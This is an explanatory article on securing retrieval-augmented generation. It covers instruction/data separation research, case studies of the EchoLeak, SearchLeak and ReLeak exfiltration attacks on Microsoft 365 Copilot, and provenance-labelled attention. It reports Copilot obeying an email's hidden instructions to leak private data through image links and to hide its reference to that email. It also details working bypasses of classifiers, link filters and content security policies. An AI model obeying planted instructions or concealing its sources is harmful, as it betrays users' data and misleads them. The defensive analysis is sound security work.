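# Trust boundaries, provenance and citation checks in retrieval-augmented generation

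## How a retrieval system answers a question, and whom it has to trust

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), ordinary software searches a collection of documents for passages that match a question, and a language model writes an answer from the best matches. Without retrieval, the model answers from what it learned in training, which stops at some date and includes nothing from a company's private files. With retrieval, the answer can be more current and can cite the passages it draws on, so that a reader can check it.

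Retrieval also lets more people affect an answer. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker can do so by writing a document that the system later fetches, without touching the model or the prompt that the user sees. Three kinds of defence try to contain this risk. Typed trust boundaries limit what each piece of text may do. With server-generated provenance, the server records where text came from. The server here is the application's ordinary code outside the model, whose behaviour does not depend on what the model writes. Citation validation checks references before a reader sees them.

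### From documents to an answer

Suppose an employee asks a company's assistant how many days there are to return a faulty laptop. Three documents in the collection mention the subject. D1 is the current official policy and gives the correct answer, 30 days. D2 is an older policy page that gives 14 days; D1 has superseded it, but nobody has deleted it. D3 is an email from an outside supplier that gives 90 days and contains a sentence telling the assistant to present that figure as company policy.

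Xu and colleagues divide the path from documents to answer into six stages. The first is the sources, which have the widest range of writers. The policy office wrote D1 and D2, but anyone who knows an employee's address can write something like D3. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) calls an attacker in this position an "external-content adversary", who controls web pages, PDFs, emails, support tickets or code repositories that a system may later retrieve.

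The server then takes in the documents, splits them into passages, and computes an embedding for each passage, which is a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It stores the results in an index. Only the server writes at this stage, but it copies what the authors wrote and can lose information in the process. For example, if D2 has the notice "superseded" at the top and the 14 days further down, the split may put them in different passages. This is also the best time for the server to record who supplied each document, when, and in which version. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list carrying this information all the way into the prompt as an open research problem, because systems tend to lose it at the search step.

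When the question arrives, the server computes an embedding for it too, finds the nearest passages and often reorders them. The employee writes the query, but the people who write the documents also influence the results, because a passage that resembles the likely question ranks higher. The server retrieves all three documents because they all discuss returning laptops, and their similarity to the question doesn't show which one is right.

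Next the server assembles the prompt from the developer's standing instructions, the employee's question and the three passages. Up to this point, the server can identify exactly which characters came from the supplier. The model then generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, including any titles, links or quotations unless the designers arrange otherwise. Finally, the server may check or alter the answer before displaying it, or may withhold it.

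Research on defences has paid little attention to content planted before retrieval, which is where most research on attacks starts. Among the 135 works that Xu and colleagues selected, 42 of the 64 attack papers start at that stage, but only 4 of the 56 defence papers do. Each paper is counted under a single main label, and the counts show where researchers have worked, not how often real systems are attacked.

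### Instructions and data in one stream

Databases once had a similar problem, SQL injection, which has a good solution. In an SQL injection (SQL is the usual language for database commands), someone types a fragment of a command into a web form, and the program pastes it into its own command and runs the result. The remedy is the parameterised query. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* explains that the developer defines all the code first and passes in each value later. For the laptop, the fixed command would amount to "find the return period for the product named ___", with "laptop" filling the blank. Whatever someone types there, the database only compares it with product names and never treats it as part of the command.

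A language model has no such blank. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that the model predicts the next token from all the text so far, and that nothing in that operation separates data from instructions. This makes indirect prompt injection possible, in which someone places instructions in a document so that a model that reads it obeys them. David C gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling the screening model to approve it. The sentence in D3 is of the same kind, and so was the email that got past the filters of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant.

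Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, turned the missing division into something measurable. They treat a model *g* as a function of two arguments, one for instructions and one for data. Take a task *s*, some data *d* and a short extra request *x*, the probe. Put the probe among the data in one run and among the instructions in another, and compare the outputs:

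sep(*g*) = E [ D( *g*(*s*, *x* + *d*), *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*) ) ]

Here D is any measure of how much two distributions of outputs differ, and E averages over many triples. A model that just joins its two arguments together scores zero, because the probe has the same effect in either place. Nobody can compute D over all possible outputs, so the practical version checks the output for a word that signals the model carried out the probe. In one test item, the model must identify the sentiment of a paragraph that ends with a request for the name of a group of crows. If the output contains "murder", the model has answered a request that it should only have analysed. The published scores are now dated, but GPT-4's rose from 20.8% to 95.3% with a carefully chosen prompt, and the model still carried out hundreds of probes despite instructions to treat them as data.

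Chat systems offer separate slots, such as a system message for the developer and a user message for the user, and training can teach a model to rank them. Recent results are discouraging. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) kept the wording of conflicting instructions fixed and varied only how they reached the model, across 14 open-weight models. When two conflicting instructions shared a message, the first won in 72 to 95% of the replies that followed either one. When they were in separate messages, its share was 23 to 63%. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, a policy in the system or developer message won less often, for every model tested, than the same text placed at the start of the conversation as a labelled user message. Training does make a difference, as OpenAI's gpt-oss models mostly followed the developer's instruction when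 they acted at all. The study covers no proprietary frontier model, but a rule that wins only most of the time, depending on where the text is placed, cannot replace a parameterised query.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) argue in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* that better training cannot completely close the gap while trusted and untrusted text pass through the same representations. If an observer sees only an internal representation and must guess whether it came from a trusted source, and both kinds are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two kinds of text produce identical distributions of representations and 1 when the distributions never overlap. A distance of 0.9 would still leave an error rate of at least 5%. Single tokens clearly overlap, since the word "return"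 has the same embedding in D1 and in D3. For the deeper layers, where the model has already mixed in context, the preprint assumes the overlap without deriving it, so it describes the difficulty clearly but does not settle the question. The argument also exempts systems that enforce the separation by construction, for example through typed attention inside the model or a policy engine outside it.

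### Three defences

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang see three trust problems in RAG: retrieved text has uncertain provenance, it sits in the same context as the developer's instructions, and systems treat it as evidence even when it is stale or hostile. The defences address these problems at different points.

A trust boundary is a point where text or a value passes from a less trusted source to a part of the system that can act on it. The supplier's email crosses one when it enters the prompt. At a *typed* trust boundary, each item carries a type or label that limits its uses, and the system enforces those limits. D1, D2 and D3 would all have a type that allows them to inform the answer but not to instruct the model. *Origin Is All You Need* (2026), which builds on origin labels (marks the server sets to identify the source of a piece of text), states that aim and adds that the defender may not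 rely on the model to infer the source from the content. Software outside the model can also enforce types. If a retrieved document tells an agent to send a file to some address, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang would have the application refuse unless the authenticated user had independently authorised it. Types do not prevent a document from supplying false information, so D3 could still make the answer wrong if its "90 days" is incorrect. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) raises the same difficulty for agents, where false data can end up in the arguments of a tool call even though the agent follows no outside instruction.

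In server-generated provenance, the server records each passage's source, version, author or uploader, time, access rights and content hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes. For each request, it gives every passage an evidence ID, which the model can refer to but cannot define. The model writes "30 days" and an ID, and the server creates the citation by looking up the ID and filling in the title, address and quoted text from its own records. Logging alone is weaker. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes logs of which documents a system retrieved, what content reached the model and which citations the model produced, and notes that such logs are not tamper-evident and that nobody has independently verified the citations in them.

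Citation validation compares the draft answer with the passages before anyone sees it, then releases, repairs or blocks it. Some checks are exact, such as whether an evidence ID belongs to this request. Checking whether a passage supports a claim is harder to automate, partly because claims relate to evidence in several ways. *GenProve* (2026) requires a model to state the relation, for instance whether it is quoting or inferring. "You have 30 days" can be quoted directly from D1. "You have until 31 March", said to an employee whose period started on 1 March, is an inference. That date isn't in the policy, so a check that requires a word-for-word match will reject a correct and useful answer. A strict check can therefore make a system safe but frustrating to use. The share of acceptable items that a check wrongly rejects is its false-positive rate.

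### Six questions about a cited claim

A reader who sees a footnote beside "30 days" will probably take it as a general assurance. It could mean at least six things.

A citation has pointer validity if it leads to text that was supplied for this request. A link to a real web page fails this check if the system never fetched the page. Whether a quotation is exact can be checked by comparing strings. Software can do both checks from the server's own records, without understanding the text.

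*Citation support*, which some papers call citation correctness, means that the cited text supports the claim. Checking it requires reading both the claim and the passage, but doesn't establish whether the passage should be believed. *Source authority* means that the source is current and entitled to settle the question. D2 was once entitled to do so but is no longer current. D3 may be the newest of the three, but it never had standing to set company policy. The system can't tell this from the words "within 14 days", so it has to use the provenance record or a rule about which office decides what.

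*Did the source influence the answer?* A model can cite a source for a figure without having relied on that source to write it. *ProvenAI* (2026) describes pipelines in which every document is authentic and every citation refers to a passage the system retrieved, but uncited passages also shaped the answer. Removing a passage and asking the question again gives some evidence of whether that passage influenced the answer. Citation faithfulness means that the cited text both supports the claim and influenced the answer.

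*Is the claim true?* The source's authority is the best available guide, but an authoritative source can be wrong. If the company extended the period this morning and nobody has updated D1 yet, an answer of 30 days is false even if it cites D1 correctly.

The table applies the questions to six possible answers, assuming that D1 is up to date and that any text quoted from D1 to D3 is an exact copy.

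| Answer shown | Pointer resolves | Quotation exact | Text supports claim | Source has authority | Source influenced answer | Claim true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days, citing D1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 30 days, citing D1, with the figure from the model's training | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 30 days, citing an invented page | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
| 14 days, citing D2 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
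| 90 days, citing D3 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| 90 days, citing D1, with the figure from D3 | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no |

The sentence in D3 is meant to produce the result in the last row. This is citation laundering, in which a false claim from one source appears with a citation to another, trusted source. A reader who opens the link will find the real policy and will notice the problem only by reading it. The invented page is the opposite case, a correct answer with a worthless citation.

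### Mistakes and attacks

The rows for D2 and D3 are identical, although the failures behind them have little in common. Someone forgot to take down D2, which was not written to mislead, while the supplier wrote D3 to get a particular result.

Much of the behaviour that looks like the result of an attack also occurs without an attacker. In an example from Zverev and colleagues, a model in a simulated email client is told only to summarise. One message, from a colleague planning a team event, asks its human reader to send back a confirmation, and the model calls the function that sends it. In *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026) tested 20 current models for a related confusion. They gave each model a text to edit, followed on the next line by a casual remark from the user, and counted how often the model included the remark in the edited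 text. Claude Opus 4.8 made this mistake in 19.0% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 32.0%. Putting markers around the pasted text cut the rates to 2.0% and 11.7%.

Each defence handles the two kinds of failure differently. An enforced type depends on the source, whatever the writer intended, so it should stop both the colleague's harmless request and the supplier's instruction. It does nothing about D2, which contains no instruction. Server-generated citations prevent references to invented pages, a common honest error, but they will still accurately cite D3 as an email that says 90 days. In knowledge poisoning, where someone adds false documents to the collection so that the system gives a chosen wrong answer, the record of origin can be genuine, as with the planted texts in the PoisonedRAG experiments. A support check will catch a model that carelessly cites D1 for the 14 days in D2, but it will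 pass an answer of 90 days that cites D3, because the supplier wrote the email to say that.

For the same reason, a failure rate measured on honest mistakes poorly predicts the rate under attack. When Panthi and colleagues added an instruction to leave out everything beyond the markers, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol no longer made the error on any of the 300 test items. But no one in that experiment was trying to defeat the markers. An attacker can keep rewording until something works, and Pant and colleagues observe that delimiters in a prompt are only tokens, which the writer of a document can forge.

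## Microsoft 365 Copilot: what happened when filters stood in for a boundary

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their mailbox, files, internal sites and chat history. Only people inside the organisation can use it, but anyone who can email an employee can add text to what it searches. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research group of the security firm Aim Security, reported to Microsoft that a single email could make Copilot send private data to an outside server. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, and Aim Labs published it on 11 June as EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

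Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 ("critical"), according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, while the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) scored it 7.5 ("high"). No one is known to have used EchoLeak against a customer, but the sources differ in how strongly they say so. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public material, reports Microsoft's statement that there was no evidence of exploitation. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), the finders' own account, says in one place that Aim Labs knew of no affected customers and in another that Microsoft had confirmed there were none. The weaker wording is safer because the attack left victims very little to notice.

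### From an email to an outgoing request

Copilot had to retrieve the email for the attack to work, but the victim did not have to open it. The researchers wrote a long message that touched on several common workplace subjects so that it would match as many questions as possible. Questions on various topics brought up the email, even though the researchers did not know how Copilot's search worked internally.

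When an employee asked such a question, Copilot put text from the email into the same context as the employee's private documents and earlier chat. The email contained instructions for the model to pick out the most sensitive item in that context and include it in the address of an image in the answer. When the browser displayed the answer, it tried to load the image, which sent the address and the private text in it on their way to the attacker. The people who discovered the attack call it zero-click, although the victim still had to ask Copilot an ordinary question.

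Ravia describes EchoLeak as the first attack of this kind on a major AI application. Willison (2025) called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, in which the model puts private data into a link and the victim clicks it. These views are compatible, since EchoLeak mainly removed the need for the victim to click.

### Four safeguards and their assumptions

Copilot's first safeguard was a classifier, a program trained to spot prompt injections in incoming text and keep them from the main model. Microsoft calls these injections XPIA, for cross-prompt injection attack. The classifier could only work if instructions meant for an assistant looked different from instructions meant for a person. Aim's email addressed its human recipient throughout and never mentioned AI or Copilot, and it got through. Ravia blames this partly on a shortage of realistic training examples.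 More examples would probably help only up to a point, because ordinary office email is full of requests. A classifier strict enough to stop every sentence a model might act on would also block much of the mailbox from the assistant.

The second safeguard removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers. It looked for links in the usual notation of Markdown, the simple formatting language the model writes in, but the program that displayed the answers also accepted Markdown's other link notations. The filter could work only if it recognized every notation the display program accepted. Adding the missing notations to the filter fixes this one case. A sturdier design puts the check in the display program, since every link has to pass through it, however the model wrote it.

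A careful reader can choose not to click a link, but browsers load images automatically. Copilot redacted images the same way as links, with the same gap. In effect, the design relied on a link filter being adequate for images, although an image that gets through does its damage immediately.

The content security policy, a list of the domains from which a web page allows the browser to load images and other material, stopped the attack at first. The attacker's domain was not on Microsoft's list, so the browser blocked the image. But such a list works only if a request to an approved domain ends there. Microsoft's had more than two dozen entries, most of them for its own services, and some of those services will fetch another address on request. The researchers first found a route through SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, which worked only if the victim had accepted an invitation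 to the attacker's site. They then found one through Teams, its chat and meeting service, which required nothing from the victim and let the data out without the browser violating the policy.

Ravia also identifies a failure in Copilot's references. Copilot normally names the documents behind an answer, but the outside email included a request not to mention it, for compliance reasons, and Copilot left it out. If the model can omit a reference, users can't rely on the references to know what the model has read. If the server had listed every retrieved passage from its own records, the email would have appeared below the answer. That would have helped an investigator more than the victim, because the browser would already have sent the data.

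The classifier checked how the email was worded, the link filter checked how the answer was written, and the content security policy checked only the first destination of a request. None of them tracked where a piece of text came from, so an attacker could pass all three checks and still use an outsider's instruction to control what happened to private data.

### Is "LLM scope violation" a new kind of flaw?

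Ravia proposes the term *LLM scope violation* for this central step, in which instructions from an untrusted source make a model attend to trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. On this view, an email from outside the organisation should have no influence over data from inside it.

Ravia's comparison suggests that the flaw is an old one. On Unix systems, a "suid" program runs with its owner's rights, whoever starts it, so ordinary users can do a few things that need an administrator's rights. If the program handles their input carelessly, they can also use it to reach files that are closed to them. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, because someone who lacks its authority controls how that authority is used. Copilot fits this description, since it could read what the employee could read and a stranger's email determined what it did with the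 results. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists confused deputies among the failures that have already occurred in operation. It argues for analysing the whole system instead of the model alone, because the surrounding software supplies the access through which a misled model does harm.

The argument for a separate name is that it might lead to better defences. Ravia gives the example of the stack overflow, one kind of buffer overflow (an error in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data), and argues that naming it separately was important for developing a specific protection against it, the stack canary. But a name helps in this way only if software can detect what it describes, and "scope violation" as defined doesn't quite meet that condition. A model attends to everything in its context as part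 of normal work. For example, the employee with the faulty laptop might ask whether the supplier's email (D3) agrees with the official policy (D1), and the model would then have to read the two together. Only the user's consent separates this from an attack, and software can't detect consent from the model's computations. Software can detect something more concrete, such as text from a private file appearing in a web address while an outside email is in the context.

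The flaw seems familiar, but the usual fix is unavailable here. Engineers can fix a conventional confused deputy by having the program check each request against the rights of whoever made it. Copilot's model could not do that reliably, because the employee's question and the attacker's email reached it as one stream of text. Ravia accepts that indirect prompt injection is the existing category that best describes EchoLeak. The new term usefully adds the idea that a source's rights should limit which data its text can affect. Software outside the model has to enforce that limit, for instance by keeping retrieved text away from the model that plans, as CaMeL and FIDES do.

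### Links and images as an outgoing channel

A web address specifies a server and what the visitor wants from it. The second part can hold almost any text, and whoever runs the server can read it in the logs. Requesting an address therefore sends a message, even if nothing useful comes back. According to a press report that SoylentNews republished as *SearchLeak exploit shows why the industry's approach to LLM security fails*, attackers turned to links and images because Copilot and most similar products stop the model from sending emails or submitting web forms. Formatting, which looked harmless, was still available.

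The assistant might have a confidential salary letter in its context when the employee asks about the laptop. If D3 could make the model write an image address that contains the salary, the supplier might find the salary in its server log. The employee would see "30 days" and perhaps a broken picture beside it. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the underlying combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. The assistant needs access to private data to be useful and can hardly avoid exposure to malicious text if it reads email, so the way to send data out is often the easiest to remove.

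One way to remove most of it is to let only the server create links, as it does when it fills in a citation from an evidence ID. The model then can't put the salary in a link, and an address the server never stored can't become one. This only works if the display program treats everything else the model writes as plain text, even if it looks like a link, and the server doesn't turn addresses quoted from D3 into live links. Anthropic's Citations feature similarly has software write the references.

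Allowing only fixed addresses still leaves a narrower channel, because the choice among them can carry information. The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) also describes ZombieAgent, an attack on ChatGPT that used a list of ready-made addresses, one for each letter and digit and one for a space. The order of the requests spelled out the data, so the model did not have to alter any address. A choice among *N* equally likely addresses carries log₂ *N* bits. With 26 letters, ten digits and a space, that is about 5.2 bits per request.

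A choice among D1, D2 and D3 reveals at most 1.6 bits, and an attacker must see the request to learn even that. If the links lead to the company's own document store, outsiders don't see the request. If the collection includes web pages that outsiders control, the server can link to its stored copies and load nothing from the originals.

### SearchLeak: a filter that acted too late

A year after EchoLeak, the security firm Varonis found an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot's enterprise search in which the filter was sound but ran at the wrong time. *SearchLeak* (Varonis, 15 June 2026) describes how the attacker put instructions in the search query of a link to a genuine Microsoft page, and Copilot treated the query as instructions. The attack needed one click and no planted document. The attacker could also tell Copilot to search any mail, calendar entries and files that the victim could open.

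Varonis had already used the same entry point against the consumer version of Copilot in an attack called Reprompt. The Hacker News reported in January 2026 that Reprompt did not affect enterprise customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot. Varonis was surprised to find later that the technique also worked on Enterprise Search. Reprompt had also shown that the safeguards against leaking data applied to the first request but not to a repetition of it.

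In Enterprise Search, Microsoft tried to make answers harmless by wrapping them in a marker that tells the browser to show any markup as text. But Copilot streams its answers, displaying them piece by piece as the model generates them, and it added the marker only at the end. Before then, the browser received raw markup and requested the image, and that request sent the data out.

The request went to Bing, which the content security policy allowed and which fetches images from addresses it receives. Bing was already on the list of approved domains that Ravia published in 2025. A year after EchoLeak, the policy still relied on requests to approved domains going no further. Microsoft rated SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) critical and has since fixed it.

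Varonis recommends cleaning streamed output during rendering instead of afterwards. More generally, a check has to finish before the content reaches any software that can act on it, which for a displayed answer is the browser.

How long a check delays the answer depends on how much text it needs. The server can turn markup into harmless text during streaming without a noticeable delay, because it needs only the latest piece of the answer and perhaps a few characters held back. Checking whether D1 supports "You have 30 days" requires at least the complete sentence and its citation. Some problems, such as two sentences that contradict each other, show up only in the whole answer.

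Suppose a model writes 50 tokens a second and an answer has 300 tokens. With streaming, the employee starts reading almost at once. If the server has to check the whole answer first, the employee waits six seconds plus the time for the check. If the server instead checks and releases one 25-token sentence at a time, the first wait falls to half a second plus a shorter check, but the server may release a sentence it would have withheld after seeing the next one. Showing a draft and withdrawing it if it fails the check would avoid the wait, but the employee may already have read "90 days" and acted on it.

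### ReLeak: data leaving by other routes

Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025, and Aim Labs became Cato AI Labs. On 3 December 2026 the group published three further attacks on Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) describes them as zero-click chains that use emails to steal data.

Most press reports agree with this. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that the researchers used AI agents to generate and test malicious prompts, that Microsoft had patched all three flaws, and that Cato knew of no affected customers. An exception is Fadilpašić's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026), whose headline describes a "campaign" that "looks to steal data from victims". That wording suggests criminals were attacking real organisations, but the researchers were describing their own tests.

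The first chain closely resembled the end of SearchLeak. Copilot put private text into the address of an image, and Bing passed it on. In the second, Copilot wrote the address into a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file, and Microsoft's background software requested it while processing the file. According to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, this could happen after the chat had ended. The third used Copilot's code interpreter, an isolated environment in which the model can run programs. The researchers' code sent data straight to an outside server, although Punto Informatico reports that Microsoft's documentation describes this environment as blocking outgoing network traffic.

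Even a perfect check of the displayed answer would have missed the second and third chains, because neither needed an on-screen image. If an assistant can create files or run code, the rule about checking first has to cover those outputs too, since a program that opens addresses in saved files can leak data just as a browser can.

Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, and Microsoft patched them between 17 September and 15 November. Infosecurity Magazine quotes the researchers' view that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells protection for AI systems. But there is some support for it, since Microsoft's injection protections failed against emails again and Bing served as a relay for the second time in six months.

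### Remedies proposed and remedies tested

Reddy and Gujral propose a long list of remedies for attacks like EchoLeak and compare eight of them in a table. Although they refer once to coverage "in our tests", they call the comparison theoretical in the table's caption and state in their limitations section that they ran no experiments. The entries below are therefore predictions.

| Remedy | What it would do | Predicted to stop the automatic leak |
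|---|---|---|
| Prompt partitioning | Mark outside text as separate from trusted text | no |
| Provenance gating | Use internal sources only, unless the user asks for others | no |
| Output policy gate | Allow only a safe subset of formatting | no |
| Allowlist or denylist for addresses | Remove or block links by domain | yes |
| Strict content security policy | Limit the domains the browser may contact | yes |
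| Signed media proxy | Load media only through a proxy that requires a signed address | yes |
| Human approval for external content | Ask a person before using it | yes |
| Monitoring of outgoing data | Look for personal details and addresses | no |

The table predicts that provenance gating would not stop the leak. This is hard to reconcile with Reddy and Gujral's statement elsewhere in the paper that EchoLeak "fails by design" if emails from unknown outside senders are never used to answer questions about internal projects, since provenance gating enforces that rule. The table also predicts that a strict content security policy would stop the leak. Copilot already had a policy, and the attack went through a domain it allowed, so this prediction is justified only if no approved service fetches other addresses on request.

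The choice between partitioning and gating matters more. Partitioning with tags depends on the model following the tags, and the previous section described how unreliably models rank text by its position or label. Provenance gating doesn't depend on the model, because the server decides what enters the context. Reddy and Gujral describe a strict version that divides sources into tiers of trust and builds each answer from a single tier. Under this version, D3 could not influence an answer based on D1 or reach the salary letter. But the assistant also couldn't tell the employee whether the supplier's offer matches company policy, which is a reasonable question. Reddy and Gujral acknowledge that such restrictions reduce functionality but don't measure by how much.

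Most of the evidence on the safeguards Microsoft deployed comes from people who broke them. Reddy and Gujral mention changes after EchoLeak that reportedly let organisations exclude outside communications from Copilot in certain contexts, and that strip some links and images from incoming text. Fourteen months after the EchoLeak fix, Cato's researchers again reported that an outside email could make Copilot disclose private data.

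## Provenance-Aware Transformers: labelling each token with its origin

None of Copilot's checks had information about where a piece of text came from. The server has this information until it joins everything into one prompt, and several defences are meant to pass it on to the model. Early versions wrote it into the prompt or trained the model to respect a marked data field. "Provenance-Aware Transformers", which researchers at Texas A&M University published in September 2026, builds it into the calculation that sets how much each token counts.

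### From markers to training

The simplest approach is to mark the retrieved text in the prompt. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, compared three ways of doing this, which they call spotlighting. Delimiting puts a symbol at each end of the document, datamarking puts one between all the words, and encoding converts the whole text into a code such as base64, which capable models can read. In each case the prompt includes an instruction not to obey anything in the marked text. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised 1,000 documents containing an instruction to reply with a single keyword, delimiting cut the attack success rate from about 60% to about 30%, datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. Datamarking did not reduce accuracy on two question-answering benchmarks, but encoding made GPT-3.5 Turbo much worse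 at its tasks. Hines and colleagues advised against plain delimiters, partly because attackers can forge them. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that spotlighting worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the injected phrases, so it disrupts known attacks more than it makes the model treat marked text as untrusted.

StruQ (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) puts the developer's prompt and the data in different fields, separated by reserved tokens. Ordinary software deletes those tokens from incoming data, so a document cannot imitate the separators. The researchers then trained models on examples with extra instructions in the data field, where the correct response ignored them. After this training, hand-written attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time. GCG, an attack that uses the model's gradients to search for an effective string of tokens,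 still succeeded against Llama in 58% of cases, down from 97%.

StruQ's training only raises the probability of the right response, while SecAlign (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) also shows the model what to avoid. Each training example contains an input with an injection, a response to the real instruction and a response to the injected one, and the model learns to prefer the response to the real instruction. The success rate fell to zero for hand-written attacks and mostly below 10% for optimised ones, with little change in the quality of ordinary answers. However, as *LocalAlign* (2026) points out, both methods build their training attacks from templates or by hand, and attackers can use other kinds.

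Defences did much worse in later tests with adaptive attackers, who revise an attack in response to the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve defences against such attackers. On agent tasks, the attack success rate against spotlighting rose from as little as 1% with a fixed set of attacks to over 95%, and the rate against Meta SecAlign, a later version of SecAlign, rose from 2% to 96%. StruQ failed in every case tested. In *May I have your Attention?* (2025), Pandya, Labunets and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the model's weights and reached success rates of 75% against a Mistral model with SecAlign and 57% against a Llama 3 model. Their attack was designed to draw the model's attention to the injected text, whereas GCG is designed to raise the probability of a chosen output. *CleanBase* (2026) still describes models with this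 kind of training as vulnerable to strong attacks in RAG.

### A ring for every token

*Origin Is All You Need*, the paper behind Provenance-Aware Transformers, argues that these failures occur because the model still has to judge for itself which text to obey. It proposes an alternative based on operating systems, where a program's rights depend on who started it. The server assigns every token a number, called a ring, before the model runs.

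| Ring | Source | In the returns example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The operator | The developer's standing instructions |
| 1 | The assistant | Its earlier replies and the answer it is writing |
| 2 | The user, and other content the operator permits | The employee's question, and perhaps D1 |
| 3 | Untrusted outside content | The supplier's email, D3 |

The server can assign rings based on the channel through which text arrived, without reading the text. The simplest policy puts all outside content in ring 3 unless the operator has a reason to trust its source. A company might therefore put its own policy pages, D1 and D2, in ring 2. D3 keeps the same ring however the supplier words it. The paper assumes that the attacker doesn't control the server's assignments or the model's weights, although the attacker may inspect the weights in the hardest test.

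A label has no effect unless the model's calculations use it, so the design adds three components that the model learns during training.

### Keeping the label visible

A language model first turns each token into an embedding. The new design also learns an *origin embedding* for each ring and adds it to the token's own:

x_i = E_token(t_i) + α · E_origin(r_i)

Here t_i is the token at position i, r_i is its ring, and α is the *origin scale*, a positive number that starts at 0.1. The word "return" therefore enters the model as a slightly different list of numbers in the employee's question than in D3.

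The model includes the scale α because, immediately after this sum, it normalises each list, rescaling it to a standard size. Suppose the token's embedding has length 1 and the origin part has length 0.1, a tenth as long. If the token embeddings grow to length 4 during training, the origin part becomes only a fortieth as long, and normalisation preserves that smaller proportion. Raising α from 0.1 to 0.4 restores the proportion to a tenth. In principle the origin embeddings could grow instead, but the researchers argue that training can adjust one number more easily than thousands.

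Earlier designs encoded each token's source in its embedding. *Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024) added a learned vector for each type of text (system, user, data and output), and *ASIDE* (2025) gave the same token different embeddings as an instruction and as data. In both designs, the model still has to learn how to use this difference. The third component of the new design acts directly on the flow of information.

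### Attention with and without the bias

Attention is the step in which a model combines information from different tokens. Each token has a query, which represents what it is looking for, and a key, which represents what it offers to others. For a query at position i and a key at position j, the usual score is

s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d

where d is the length of the lists q and k. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

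w_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im)

In these models, the sum runs over position i and every position before it. The model then averages information from those positions according to the weights. The calculation has no term for a token's source.

The new design adds a number that depends only on the two rings:

s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d + b(r_i, r_j)

The sixteen values of b form a four-by-four table that every layer shares. At the start of the second training stage, b(1,3) and b(2,3) are −δ, where δ is a large positive number, and all other entries are 0. The entry b(1,3) reduces how much the assistant's tokens draw on outside text (D3). The entry b(2,3) closes an indirect route, in which a user's token picks up information from D3 and the assistant's tokens then draw on that user's token. The operator's instructions need no penalty as long as they come first, because their tokens cannot attend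 to later ones.

Suppose the assistant is about to write the number of days and can attend to only four tokens. The scores below are invented. The setting δ = 8 is also invented, because the paper does not report the value of δ.

| Token | Ring | Score | Weight without bias | Score with bias | Weight with bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's instruction | 0 | 1 | 7.2% | 1 | 15.5% |
| Employee's question | 2 | 2 | 19.7% | 2 | 42.2% |
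| "30" in D1 | 2 | 2 | 19.7% | 2 | 42.2% |
| "90" in D3 | 3 | 3 | 53.4% | −5 | 0.04% |

The bias reduces D3's share of the attention from more than half to almost none, and the difference goes to the other three in proportion to their existing weights.

Let U be the total weight on ring 3 before the bias. The bias multiplies the odds on ring 3, U/(1 − U), by exp(−δ), however many ring 3 tokens there are. With δ = 8, this divides the odds by about 2,981.

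The paper describes the result as a "physical-level separation", but a finite penalty is weaker than that phrase suggests. If an attacker could raise D3's score from 3 to 11, the bias would bring it back to 3 and D3 would regain its 53.4%. This may be hard in a real model, which has many layers and limits on how high a score can go. But the attacker can still influence the part of the score that depends on content, even though they can't change the ring. An infinite penalty couldn't be offset this way, but it would make ring 3 invisible to the assistant.

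### Two stages of training

The researchers added these components to SmolLM2-360M, LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The largest has about eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

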